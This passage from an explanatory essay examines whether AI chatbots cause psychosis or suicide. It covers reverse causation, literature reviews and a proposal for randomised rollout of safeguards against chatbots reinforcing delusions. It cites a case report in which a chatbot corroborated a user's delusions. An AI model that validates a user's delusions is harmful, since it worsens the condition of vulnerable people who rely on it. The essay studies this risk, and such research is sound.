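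The main difficulty is that early psychosis may cause heavy chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Even a clear excess of cases during heavy use could therefore appear without the chatbot causing any harm. Vaccine studies had less trouble with this, because a clot that hasn't formed yet can't affect whether someone gets vaccinated.

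No cohort, registry or self-controlled study seems to have measured the effect of chatbots on suicide or new cases of psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, including conceptual papers, tests of chatbots on invented patients, and studies that correlate problematic use with symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation*, also a literature review, concludes that the evidence on AI-associated psychosis can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, calls for long-term studies of whole populations.

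AI companies could run a better test, because they decide who gets which version of a chatbot. When OpenAI has a new safeguard against reinforcing delusions, it could give it to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. Loneliness and existing illness would then be about equally common in both groups, and the background trend would affect both alike. OpenAI's 800 million users are more than enough for two groups of 34 million. The company could compare signs of psychosis in the two groups' conversations, using the same detector for both. This would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of chatbots as a whole, and would miss anyone who became too ill to keep using the chatbot.
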